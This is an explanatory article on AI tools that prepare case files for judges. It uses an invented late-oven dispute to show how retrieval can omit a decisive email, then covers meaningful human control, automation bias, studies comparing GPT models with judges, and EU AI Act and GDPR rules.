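# Human Control of AI That Prepares Cases for Judges

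## How cases are prepared for judges and where AI enters

Courts in several countries have begun to use artificial intelligence to prepare case files before a judge decides. The software processes the parties' filings and produces a document for the judge, such as a timeline, a summary of each side's position or, in some courts, a proposed judgment. The judge reviews it before ruling. Lawyers and engineers call this a human in the loop, meaning that a person must review or approve a machine's output before it takes effect. A judge can do this and still have little control over the result. Meaningful human control is a stricter standard, which requires that the judge can understand, question and change the outcome as well as sign it. How far a judge can do so depends a good deal on what happens to the file before it reaches the judge.

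### From the first filing to the judge

A civil case starts when a claimant files a document stating what they want from the court and why. The other side answers, and both add evidence such as contracts, letters, invoices and expert reports. The Victorian Law Reform Commission, in *Current and emerging uses of AI in courts and tribunals*, divides a case into stages before, during and after the hearing, and notes that most civil matters settle before any hearing. In cases that don't settle, the file can grow large, and some courts receive thousands of similar cases. In October 2022 a German appeal court had more than 13,000 diesel-emissions cases pending, with complaints that often ran past 100 pages, according to the Greek Ministry of Justice's list of court AI tools, *ΕΦΑΡΜΟΓΕΣ ΤΝ ΣΤΑ ΔΙΚΑΣΤΙΚΑ ΣΥΣΤΗΜΑΤΑ* (2026) ("AI applications in judicial systems").

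Judges rarely do all the first reading themselves. In November 2019 the advisory council of judges at the Council of Europe (2019), the human-rights organisation in Strasbourg, adopted an opinion on judicial assistants, the legally educated staff who help judges. According to the opinion, their tasks include research, writing memos on legal questions and drafting judgments. In the United States, a law clerk is often a recent graduate who works for one judge, while a research attorney is a staff lawyer who writes memoranda for the court. Governments told the Council of Europe that they employ assistants because it costs less to have junior staff prepare cases and draft judgments, and because the work trains future judges. The Netherlands added in its reply that assistants are a sounding board, especially for a judge who sits alone. This function is easy to overlook when software takes over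 the summary, but it lets a judge ask a clerk who has read the file what the clerk left out and why.

On many European courts, one member of the bench, the reporting judge, prepares the case by studying the file in depth on behalf of colleagues. The Cour de cassation (2025), France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, described how it handles appeals in an April 2025 report on its possible uses of AI. The court receives about 13,500 cases a year. In a civil appeal, the appellant's lawyer files a statement of grounds, and lawyers in the court's documentation service give it a subject code from a list of more than 900. The code determines which section of which chamber receives the case. Judges in that chamber check the code, list the grounds of appeal and estimate how hard the case is, considering for instance whether the question is new or earlier decisions conflict. If the court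 already has a settled answer, the case goes to a smaller bench. The reporting judge then writes a report, and an advocate general, a senior legal officer who advises the court, writes an opinion.

Several people sort and label an appeal before anyone drafts a judgment. The court's working group saw a use for AI in finding precedents at this stage, but wanted only humans to decide whether to use a smaller bench.

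### Six documents and a late oven

In an invented example, a bakery orders an oven for delivery on 1 March. The oven arrives on 29 March, and the bakery sues the supplier for €18,000 in lost sales. Clause 14 of the contract bars any claim for delay unless the buyer gives written notice within seven days of the missed date. The supplier argues that the bakery gave no notice in time. On 4 March, however, the bakery's owner emailed the supplier: "The oven still isn't here and we are turning customers away." A printout of that email is on page 212 of a 380-page file, among letters about colours, plugs and payment. The outcome probably depends on whether the email counts as notice, which is open to argument, but the report prepared for the judge leaves the email out.

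Preparation can produce six kinds of document, each of which does more of the judge's own work than the one before. A chronology lists the dated events. In this case it gives the order, the missed date, the delivery and the lawsuit, and no reader would notice that an entry for 4 March is missing, because every chronology skips most days. A position summary briefly states what each party claims, on what facts and on what legal grounds. "The supplier denies that it received timely notice" would be an accurate line in it. The issue list turns those positions into questions for the court, and here the missing email matters. If the email is included, the question is whether its wording satisfies clause 14, but if it is left out, the question becomes whether the bakery gave any notice at all, which looks easy to answer.

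A technical flag marks a point in the file that may be a legal, procedural, numerical or scientific problem, and draws the judge's attention to it. In the oven case, it might read "clause 14: no written notice found, claim may fail". A preliminary report brings together the facts, positions and issues before the decision, sometimes with a proposed outcome. The draft ruling comes last and gives a proposed decision with reasons. In the oven case, it dismisses the claim, and the judge may edit and sign it.

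A bare chronology leaves all the weighing to the judge, whereas a draft ruling leaves the judge to agree or object. But in the oven case the error entered in the chronology, which looked like the most harmless document, and was repeated in everything built on it.

### How software turns a file into a report

The newer tools are built on large language models, AI systems trained on text that produce text in reply to instructions and documents. A model writes its answer piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. Designs differ, but a common one has five steps, and the email on page 212 can be mishandled at each step.

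1. Text recognition. Software converts scanned pages into characters. A faint or crooked printout may come out as "4 May" instead of "4 March", or as nothing.
2. Splitting. The software cuts the text into passages of a few hundred words. If a cut falls between the email's header and its body, the complaint about the oven loses its date.
3. Retrieval. For each question, the software picks out the passages that seem most relevant. A second model turns the question and every passage into lists of numbers, built so that texts with similar meaning get similar lists. The software then scores each passage *p* against the question *q*, usually by the cosine of the angle between the two lists, (*q* · *p*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*p*‖), and keeps the top few.
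4. Generation. The language model receives the question and the chosen passages and writes the text. It may leave a passage out, or flatten it: "the bakery complained about the delay" is true of the email and drops both the date and the fact that the complaint was in writing.
5. Citation. The software attaches page references to the sentences of the report. A reference can point to the wrong page, and an omitted email gets no reference at all.

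Retrieval is the step where the loss of a readable, intact passage is hardest to notice. Suppose the oven file yields 450 passages and the software keeps 20. For the question "Did the buyer give written notice of delay under clause 14?", the contract and the lawyers' pleadings score well because they use those very words. The owner's email contains neither "notice" nor "delay". If it ranks 21st, the language model never receives it and can't use it when writing. Some models accept several hundred pages at once, which lets a developer skip splitting and retrieval for a file of this size. Even then, the text can contain misread characters, and the model can leave out important material when it summarizes the file.

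### Checking the report

Errors in a report are either errors of statement, where something in the report is false or distorted, or errors of omission, where a relevant fact or argument is left out. A judge can look for errors of statement with a source check, which compares a statement in the report with the passage of the file that it cites. To look for omissions, the judge can do an independent reading, which means reading the file itself without the report as a guide. Every sentence in the oven report could pass a source check, because each one is true and each page reference is correct. Only someone who reads through the bundle of letters would find the email it leaves out.

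Two habits of mind that psychologists have studied for decades partly determine whether the judge reads the bundle. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, or to miss what the machine did not mention. The Cour de cassation gives an example in discussing a possible tool that would check a judge's draft for missing grounds of appeal. An alert would send the judge back to the parties' filings, but if the tool raised no alert, rightly or wrongly, the judge would tend to be reassured that nothing was missing. Anchoring is the tendency of a first figure, account or draft to pull a later judgment towards it. A judge who has already read that the bakery's claim fails for lack of notice may still find the email but treat it as a mere complaint.

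The parties are another safeguard. Under the adversarial principle, each party has the right to know and answer whatever could influence the court. If the bakery's lawyer sees the report before the hearing, she can quickly point to page 212, but if only the judge sees it, the bakery may not learn until the judgment that the email played no part.

### What courts use and what they plan

Official accounts of AI in courts cover tools in use as well as trials and ideas. At the time of its report, the Cour de cassation had two AI tools in service. One, from 2019, hides names and other identifying details in published decisions. The other, from 2020, routes civil appeals to the right chamber more than 90% of the time. Staff still check its choices, and the twelve lawyers in the documentation service who handle routing spend 25% to 40% of their working time on that task. Neither tool describes a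 dispute to a judge. A third project, "Divergences", was still exploratory. It aims to detect conflicting interpretations within the court's case law, and by April 2025 it could assign keywords to decisions with 75% success and match related decisions with 35% success.

The tools closest to case preparation existed only as proposals. One was a map of the dispute, with a chronology of the proceedings and a diagram of the relationships between the parties. On a scale from 0 to 3, the working group gave it 2 for efficiency and 0 for quality improvement, and doubted that affordable software would be able to identify those relationships. Another was a drafting aid that would help reporting judges find useful blocks of text in earlier reports, opinions and decisions. The group expressly ruled out having it generate whole documents.

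Automatic summaries of the parties' pleadings fared worse, and the group set them aside for the time being. It feared that a model would take passages out of context and even reverse their meaning, so that checking a summary could take longer than reading the pleadings. The group preferred software that highlights relevant passages in the original text, or that summarises only what the judge has already read and selected. It was judging the models of early 2025, which later ones have well surpassed. The report is also not entirely consistent about summaries, since it records good recent results in summarising the court's own decisions but then rejects automatic summaries of decisions for publication as too unreliable.

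The main Europe-wide survey is the *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026) by CEPEJ, the Council of Europe's commission for the efficiency of justice. CEPEJ keeps a public register of digital and AI tools for courts, which held 176 tools by June 2026. Of the 51 added in 2025, 33 fell under "decision support", though many tools count in two categories. Most were in operation, and a significant number were still pilots. CEPEJ had received no report of decisions made by machine without human supervision. It also found that countries had no systematic way of collecting data on how the tools affect justice, and it saw no evidence that AI makes decisions fairer or more accurate.

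The count of 176 is a poor measure of how many judges receive machine-generated summaries, because "decision support" also includes suicide-prevention cameras in German prisons and general chatbots such as ChatGPT in the copy of the register that the Greek Ministry of Justice published in February 2026. Fewer entries concern case preparation.

| Tool | Place | What it is for | Status, February 2026 |
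| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SIGMA | Brazil, a federal regional court | Compares filings with a court unit's own templates and suggests drafts of reports and judgments | Functional |
| Chat-TF | Switzerland | Removes names, sends the text to an outside chatbot (for a summary, say) and restores the names | Functional |
| Codefy | Hesse, Germany | Structures case files, with an assistant for construction disputes | Pilot |
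| MAKI | Lower Saxony, Germany | Groups mass claims and offers decision patterns; users also try it on asylum hearings, for summaries and contradictions in statements | Pilot |
| FRAUKE | Frankfurt, Germany | Assembles air-passenger judgments from text blocks that AI selects | Pilot |
| Assistant for civil cases | Mainz, Germany | Answers questions about the file, summarises it and separates disputed from undisputed facts | Planned |
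| StruKI | Germany, national | Structures court documents, evidence and witness statements | Planned |
| Case-law model | Bulgaria | Drafts judicial decisions from binding and selected case law | Planned |

The sources do not always make clear whether a system is planned, on trial or in use. CEPEJ's June 2026 report describes the Bulgarian model in the present tense, but the February list has it as a plan. The Cour de cassation wrote in 2025 that courts in two German states, including Lower Saxony, were using systems able to generate a chronology of a dispute. That may refer to trials, since MAKI was still a pilot ten months later. The Victorian Law Reform Commission says AI could provide chronologies and summaries for judges, and reports that courts in Victoria do not use AI to decide cases.

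Courts have adopted some tools with more influence before others with less. SIGMA already suggests drafts of judgments, the most influential kind of help, while the Mainz table of disputed and undisputed facts, which ranks near the bottom for influence, is still only planned. This is probably largely because drafting from templates is easiest when thousands of claims differ only in a flight number or a car model. A one-off dispute about an oven gives the software no such pattern to follow.

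## What would make a judge's control meaningful

The judge in the oven case formally has full control, because the judge can edit the report or refuse to sign it. But nothing in the report looks wrong, so the judge signs it, and the email on page 212 plays no part in the decision. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from a debate about weapons that select their own targets after someone launches them, a much harsher version of the same problem. Governments and campaigners widely agreed that people should keep meaningful control over such weapons, but had no detailed account of what that meant.

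In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that a system is under meaningful human control only if it meets two conditions, tracking and tracing. Being in the loop is not enough, since a person in the loop may only press a button when a light comes on. Even someone who causes the outcome on purpose may have little idea of what the system can do. They intended the account to apply beyond weapons, and it fits a court quite well.

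### Tracking: would the report have changed?

Tracking means that a system responds to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts those reasons depend on. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took the test for this from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if they would have believed otherwise had the facts been different. One of their examples is a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies. It sorted new pictures correctly, but it did so by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

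The same test works on the oven report. Let *P* be the statement "the file contains a written complaint from the buyer, dated within seven days of 1 March". Tracking then requires two things:

- if *P* were true, the report would mention the complaint;
- if *P* were false, the report would not mention one.

The report meets the second requirement but not the first. Its flag, "no written notice found", would read the same whether or not the email was in the file. A court could check for this without knowing how the model works internally. Staff would take some closed cases, add or remove a decisive document, run the software again and see whether the report changed.

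Besides the facts, someone has to settle whose reasons the system should follow. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave that open, since it depends on the norms of the field. In a court the answer is presumably the law as the judge reads it. Suppose the judge thinks clause 14 requires only that the supplier learn of the delay in writing. Then an angry email matters a great deal. If the software looked only for a formal notice, it applied a stricter reading of the clause before the judge had considered the question. So the judge needs a way to tell the software what counts as notice, and to get a different report if that definition changes. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of doctors' attitudes to decision-support software, draws a similar practical lesson for medicine, that the system must be able to adjust to moral or factual input.

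The condition requires only enough reliability for the purpose, which a designer can achieve by simplifying the surroundings as well as by improving the machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot cope with cyclists. A court does something similar when it limits a tool to flight-delay claims, where the files differ in only a few details.

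### Tracing: who understood the system and will answer for it?

Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects.

The term "tracing" comes from cases like the drunk driver, who is in no state to make choices at the moment of the crash but whose responsibility for it traces back to the decision to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to pilots. Before entering an automated cockpit, a pilot should check whether it will allow them to do what duty requires, and the designers should make that check possible. For a judge, this moves part of the control to before any case arrives, when the court chooses the software and the judge learns its limits.

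Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also describe how tracing can fail when nobody means any harm. The programmers know the machine's limits but assume that the commanders will take responsibility for using it, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the machine. The same could easily happen in the oven case. The developer knows that only 20 of the 450 passages reach the language model but assumes the judge will read the file anyway, while the judge knows they are responsible for the judgment but assumes all of the passages reach the model. The tracing condition requires at least one person who both understands the system's limits and accepts responsibility for its use.

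On this account, that person could be an engineer or a court official. A court probably needs that person to be the judge who decides the case, because the parties can address their objections to nobody else. The judge needs to know fairly little about the software: which documents went into it, which scans it failed to read, how much of the file reached the model, and what sort of material it tends to miss.

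### Oversight that protects the software

Both conditions can fail in a court that follows every rule about human review. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, argued that such rules can do active harm. He surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human input. None of the seven defined "meaningful" precisely, but together they suggested three requirements: the reviewer can override the system, understands how it works, and weighs all the relevant information without relying on the system.

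Green then compared each ingredient with the research. People do override algorithms, but typically in ways that make the results worse. Explanations of a system's output can raise people's trust in it even when the output is wrong. Automation bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to verify. Green concluded that an oversight rule gives officials and the public a false sense of security, so agencies adopt tools they would otherwise have had to fix or reject.

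His main legal example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The court relied on the sentencing judge's discretion to correct for the program's flaws, and it upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is self-defeating. A score can improve decisions only by changing some of them, so the court has no use for a score that may only accompany decisions the judge would have reached anyway. The same objection applies when a judge says that a preliminary report had no influence on the ruling.

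When something goes wrong, the reviewer is also the obvious person to blame. Police in Detroit arrested a man because of a plainly wrong match from a facial recognition system. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed the investigation on television, not the technology. Yet the chief had admitted elsewhere that the system was wrong 96% of the time. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) had already named this pattern. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human absorbs the blame and the technology is protected, in the words of EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

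These findings may apply only partly to judges. Most of Green's evidence concerns scores and matches, which give a reviewer no text to check. A report with page references lets judges read the cited pages, so they may well catch more false statements than those studies suggest. Green also mentions an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a tool's errors. Judges also have far more independence than detectives. But where a ministry picks the software and sets the caseload, the judge answers for a system designed by others and has to work to their timetable.

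Green would move the main safeguard to before an agency adopts a tool. The agency would have to justify the tool in writing, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and the public would have to review and approve that justification. This fits the tracing condition because someone would have to find out what the tool can do before anyone relies on it.

### Is assisting a judge safer than replacing one?

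Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and one of the most senior judges in England and Wales, is less sure about machine assistants for judges than many people who reject machine judges. In an August 2026 lecture in Sydney, *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary* (Vos, 2026), he said that courts should not impose machine-made decisions on people who have not consented to them. The problem he found most difficult was where to draw the line between these and machine-assisted decisions. He had seen the leading chatbots' answers to this question, and each contained a concession that machine-made judgments might infringe the rule of law and an assertion that machine-assisted ones do not raise the same issues.

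Vos doubts that judges will have enough time, because software can produce its "assistance" much faster than they can check it. If a judge receives 1,000 decisions, he said, economic and time pressure will inevitably lead the judge to approve what the machine recommends. At ten minutes each, 1,000 drafts would take 167 hours, or more than four working weeks. The philosophers who follow Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven share this worry. According to *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, a paper from October 2025, involving a person guarantees little when the system works at a pace and scale far beyond human capabilities.

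Using software to assist judges can arguably be riskier than openly letting it decide cases. A court that openly handed decisions to software would need a legal basis and would hopefully demand strong proof that the software was reliable. A court that buys an assistant can accept weaker proof because the judge is expected to catch errors. If the judge stops catching them, the software is deciding cases on that weaker proof. Judges who spend years correcting drafts may also lose some of the skill they need to correct them.

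Whether assistance is worse depends on how closely the assisting work is tied to judging. Transcribing a hearing is a separate task, and everyone who was in the room can compare the software's transcript with what they heard. Summarizing a file is different, because choosing what matters in it is already part of judging. Assistance is therefore not safer in every case, but it is safer when the judge has the time and the means to disagree.

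Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, is more cautious overall. Vos quoted from Bell (2026), *Corporate responsibility and directors’ duties in the era of Artificial Intelligence*, in which Bell called his approach "relatively conservative". His concerns include poor training data, embedded bias, breaches of confidentiality and invented facts. Two others bear directly on review. Users don't understand how the platform works underneath, which is a failure of tracing. The software also gives confident answers but changes or withdraws them when challenged, so a judge learns very little about a report by asking the software "are you sure?"

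Vos replied that people make mistakes too. They have conscious and unconscious biases, and judges should be wary of "illogically holding AI to a different standard". The models are improving quickly, and critics tend to overlook the hours of drudgery AI saves on summaries and chronologies. A lawyer who files an invented case deserves the blame whether it came from a pupil or a chatbot.

This is a fair point about error rates, but it does less to address the problem of checking. Vos's first rule is that nobody may use the software's work without human checking, yet he also predicts that judges who are given enough drafts will stop checking them. The comparison with a human assistant is also limited, because a clerk makes mistakes in the cases that clerk prepares, while a weakness in shared software can recur in every file a court processes.

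### The arithmetic of review

A small formula shows what a reviewer adds. Suppose a complete report on a case should cover a certain number of items, each of which is either right or wrong. Let *e* be the share of items the software gets wrong, *c* the share of those that the judge catches and corrects, and *f* the share of correct items that the judge wrongly changes. After review, the share of wrong items is

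*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

The first term is the rate of errors that the judge misses, and the second is the rate of errors that the judge introduces. With *e* = 5%, *c* = 50% and *f* = 1%, the result is 2.5% + 0.95% = 3.45%. A 40-item report would start with 2 errors on average and end with about 1.4. These values are invented to illustrate the calculation, and real catch rates have to come from experiments.

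| Situation | *e* | *c* | *f* | Errors in 40 items before review | After review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful review | 5% | 50% | 1% | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Judge signs without checking | 5% | 0% | 0% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Judge edits but catches nothing | 5% | 0% | 1% | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Better software, same judge | 1% | 50% | 1% | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Review helps only if the judge removes more errors than the judge adds, so *c*, the share of the software's errors that the judge catches, must exceed *f*(1 − *e*)/*e*, where *e* is the software's error rate and *f* is the share of its correct results that the judge wrongly changes. If *e* is 5% and *f* is 1%, the judge has to catch 19% of the errors to break even. If the software improves until *e* is 1% and *f* stays the same, the judge has to catch 99% of them. So as the software improves, the same way of reviewing can start to do harm unless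 the judge also becomes more careful about what to change.

The formula's main weakness is that it gives all errors the same weight. A wrong date for a letter about plugs does no harm, while the missing email may decide the oven case.

It also hides a difference in how judges find errors. A judge checks a source by starting from a sentence in the report, and an omitted fact has no such sentence, so *c* is close to zero for omissions. It isn't exactly zero, because a judge who looks up page 210 may happen to turn to page 212 and find the omitted fact there.

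Suppose one of the two errors in the 40-item report is a false statement and the other is an omission. Even a judge who checks every reference perfectly will catch only the false statement. The overall catch rate is then 50%, and the report still ends up with about 1.4 errors, the same as in the first row of the table.

Independent reading can help a judge catch more omissions, but it uses up the time the report was meant to save. Random spot checks help little, since a judge who reads 20 pages of the 380-page file at random has about a 5% chance of reaching the email. The report's argument depends on missing notice, so the judge would do better to read all the letters between the parties from the week after 1 March in full.

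### When the software is more accurate than the judge

The last row of the table raises the objection that if software makes fewer mistakes than judges do, a judge who reviews its work may mostly add errors. Two studies by Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and the researcher Shivam Saran provided some early evidence for this, using models that newer ones have since surpassed.

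In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that other researchers had used in an experiment on 31 US federal judges. The experiment varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic, which should not matter in law, and whether precedent favoured upholding or reversing the conviction, which should. GPT-4o tended to follow the precedent and showed no effect of sympathy. The judges did roughly the opposite. When the precedent favoured upholding the conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld it in all 25 runs, while the judges mostly reversed it.

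The second study used a more ordinary dispute. A passenger with $750,000 in damages for pain and similar harm sues the driver, and the judge must decide which state's law applies. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska law has no cap. In the original experiment, 61 federal judges chose the legally correct state 52% of the time. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave the same papers to GPT-5, which chose correctly in all 200 runs. In the formula, *e* is therefore zero and the first term drops out, leaving a final error rate of *f*, because a judge's changes to correct answers could only introduce errors.

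How much this proves depends on what counts as an error. Half of the versions used a flexible standard, which applies the law of the state with "the most significant relationship" to the dispute. Posner and Saran doubt that this standard permits only one answer. They also note that the judges applied the Kansas cap in 31% of cases, when the law called for it in 46%. Some of the judges may have thought it unjust to cut a badly injured woman's compensation by two thirds. If so, some of what the formula counts under *f* is judges doing their job, which again raises the question of whose reasons the system should track.

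The studies are also weak evidence about case preparation. The judges had 50 minutes for the car case and no clerks. More importantly, both the judges and GPT-5 received papers with the facts already found, so neither had to find an email among letters about plugs. The studies therefore tested how accurately they applied law to settled facts, but not how well they noticed which facts a file contains.

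*Judge AI* did include a step that resembles preparation. The trial judgment alone was about 164,000 words, too long for GPT-4o, so the model worked from summaries of the judgment and the precedent. Some newer models that could take the full text did respond to sympathy, and Posner and Saran suspect that the summaries had removed the subtle cues. That explanation is odd because, by their own account, those cues appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

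Posner and Saran did not conclude that GPT-4o was the better judge. It decided much as law students had in the same experiment, and few people would prefer students to experienced judges. They concede, though, that there may be no objective standard for deciding who judges better.

Defenders of human review can also answer that a court owes the parties more than accuracy, including a ruling made with authority. A ruling binds people because the state appointed someone to make it, so a more accurate document from another source would not be binding. Vos makes a related point when he says that only legislation could remove the right to a human decision. The need for authority explains why a judge must decide, but not why the judge should rework 40 items that software has probably got right.

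One answer is that having to give reasons makes a judge's control meaningful, because an outcome that nobody can justify in legal terms cannot stand. This does constrain judges, but *Judge AI* shows its limits. Sympathy appeared to sway the judges' decisions, yet none of them mentioned it in their written reasons. Three of the 31 judges gave reasons that pointed towards upholding the conviction and then voted to reverse it. GPT-4o made no such mistake, although the judges had a one-hour limit.

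Accountability is probably the better ground for human review, because a judge can answer to the parties and to a higher court in a way that software can't. But Elish's argument applies here, since a judge who had no real chance of finding the email can take the blame for missing it without having had any control. Accountability therefore supports human review only where the tracing condition holds.

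Posner and Saran suggest dividing the work so that AI resolves low-stakes disputes governed by mechanical rules, subject to review by human judges. By the arithmetic above, routine review is likely to help least in these cases, because the software's error rate should be lowest there. Review at a party's request would make better use of the judge's time. Parties tend to object where they think something is wrong, so errors are probably more common in the cases they challenge, and the judge can use the objection to find the relevant part of the file.

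## What laws and court guidance require

Nearly every rule on AI in courts requires the judge to review the software's output. The rules differ much more on whether the judge must also read the file and whether the parties must be told that software prepared the case. In the oven case, these two requirements matter more than reviewing the output, which would not have led the judge to the email on page 212.

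### High-risk court tools under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which are legal but must meet requirements on accuracy, documentation and human oversight. Under point 8(a) of Annex III, these include systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts of a case. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the EU's executive interprets this point. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte reported in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* that the Commission presented the draft on 19 May 2026 with no timetable for adopting it. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

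On the Commission's reading, whether the entry covers a tool depends only on the tool's intended purpose. The provider, usually the developer, cannot avoid the entry by requiring a judge to review the output. This blocks one of the practices that worried Green, in which an agency adopts flawed software on the promise that people will check it. The entry extends to tools that court-appointed experts use on the court's instructions, but not to the parties' own tools. The supplier's lawyer could run the same model on the same file without any of the high-risk duties.

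Article 6(3) then lets a provider exempt a listed system that meets any one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of finished human work;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- it performs a preparatory task before an assessment.

A system that profiles people cannot use the exemption. Providers assess whether their own tools qualify, but they must document their reasons and register the tools in an EU database. Authorities can later reclassify a tool and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

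Applied to the documents in the oven case, the Commission's examples point to these results:

| Document or task | Nearest example in the Commission's draft | Probable status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chronology | A timeline of events documented in the evidence | Outside the entry |
| Position summary | A summary or selection of key arguments from a hearing transcript | Open to argument |
| Issue list | Software that identifies the relevant legal aspects and summarises the text | High-risk |
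| Technical flag ("claim may fail") | A recommendation on whether a case is admissible | High-risk |
| Preliminary report with a proposed outcome | A tool for repetitive cases that extracts facts, finds similar decisions and suggests text | High-risk |
| Draft ruling | Draft decisions, even in small claims | High-risk |
| Check of the judge's own draft | Software that lists factual points the draft does not address | Exempt |

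The error in the oven case began in the chronology, yet a stand-alone chronology tool is not subject to the high-risk duties. It is subject to them if it is one module of a system that also writes the report, because the Commission assesses such a system as a whole.

The last row describes a different way of using the software. The judge reads the file independently and writes a draft, and the software then checks the draft against the file for omissions. It might report that the draft never mentions the complaint of 4 March. If it reports nothing, the Cour de cassation's worry about false reassurance still applies.

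### Is a position summary only preparatory?

A developer could reasonably argue that a position summary is preparatory work. It restates what the parties wrote, proposes no outcome, and reaches the judge before any weighing begins. Recital 53, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists indexing, searching, processing and linking as examples of preparatory work, and "processing" is a broad word. If a timeline that software reconstructs from the evidence is outside the entry, a list of each side's claims with page references seems to go only slightly further. The developer could also argue that heavy duties on a modest, purpose-built summariser may push judges towards general chatbots, whose makers never intended them for courts.

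The argument against exempting a position summary starts from the Commission's view that exemptions should be read narrowly because the rules protect fundamental rights. Under recital 53, the output's possible effect on the later assessment must be "very low". The Commission's example of a preparatory tool gives an official the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines without analysing the case at hand, whereas a position summary deals only with that case. The Commission also warns that a transcription tool, normally outside the entry, could be treated differently once AI summarises the transcript or selects the key arguments.

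How the software selects material also matters. The Commission does not count a tool's work as a narrow procedural task if the tool ranks material or labels it "useful" or "less useful" for the human assessment. A tool that sorts visa files can qualify, but only if it does not filter out or hide documents. In the oven case, the software did not strictly hide the 430 passages it did not select, because the judge could still open them, but the summary reads as if they didn't exist.

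The case against exemption seems stronger for any summary that condenses. A tool that copies the parties' numbered claims into two columns, word for word and in full, might well qualify for exemption because it selects nothing. Once the software determines which facts support a claim, it affects what the judge looks for next.

### Article 14 and its new date

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of what the article calls automation bias, their possible tendency to rely too much on the output, particularly when a system supplies information or recommendations for a human decision. Under Article 26, the court using the system must assign oversight to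 people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also inform individuals when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them.

The duty to make the system's limits understandable would help most with the oven report. It is close to the tracing condition, because a judge can hardly understand this system's limits without learning that most of the file never reaches the language model. The power to disregard the report helps less, since the judge has no reason to use it. Awareness of automation bias also protects little if Green is right that training does not cure it. Article 14 does not expressly require the judge to read the file.

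None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July and moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Slovenian regulator AKOS, in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, gives the same date for everything on the Annex III list, which includes the court tools. Legislators delayed the duties because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late.

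The same regulation softened a duty that affects judges' training. The original Act required organisations to ensure that their staff were literate in AI. They now have to take measures to support the development of that literacy, so a court could arguably comply by offering a course, even if nobody attends it.

### When a preparatory score is the decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply when a contract requires such a decision, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. A judge's signature appears to take a ruling outside the article, because the decision is no longer "solely" automated.

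The Court of Justice narrowed that way out in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely a person is to meet their payment obligations and sells the score to lenders. After a lender received a poor score and refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

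The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that, for consumer loans, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The Court also saw a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision. The agency would then owe the applicant no explanation under the rules on automated decisions, and the lender would lack the information to give one.

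The same reasoning could apply to a judge who relies on a draft ruling as a lender relies on a score. If judges sign 98 of every 100 drafts without changing the result, a losing party could argue that the software made the decision and that the signature was a formality. The Court's test concerns reliance, whatever the quality of the score, so that argument could hold even if judges agree so often only because the drafts are good.

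Several differences weaken the analogy:

- A judge must hear the parties and give reasons, so there is a real human process between the draft and the outcome, at least on paper.
- One court holds the file, runs the software and gives the judgment, so the parties know whom to ask. The gap between agency and lender has no exact counterpart.
- A score points towards yes or no. A chronology or a neutral position summary doesn't, and it is hard to see how drawing on it could amount to a decision.
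- Article 22 protects only natural persons. The bakery's owner could rely on it as a sole trader, but a bakery company could not.
- The GDPR allows governments to restrict the right by law, including to protect judicial independence and court proceedings. Criminal courts come under a separate directive.

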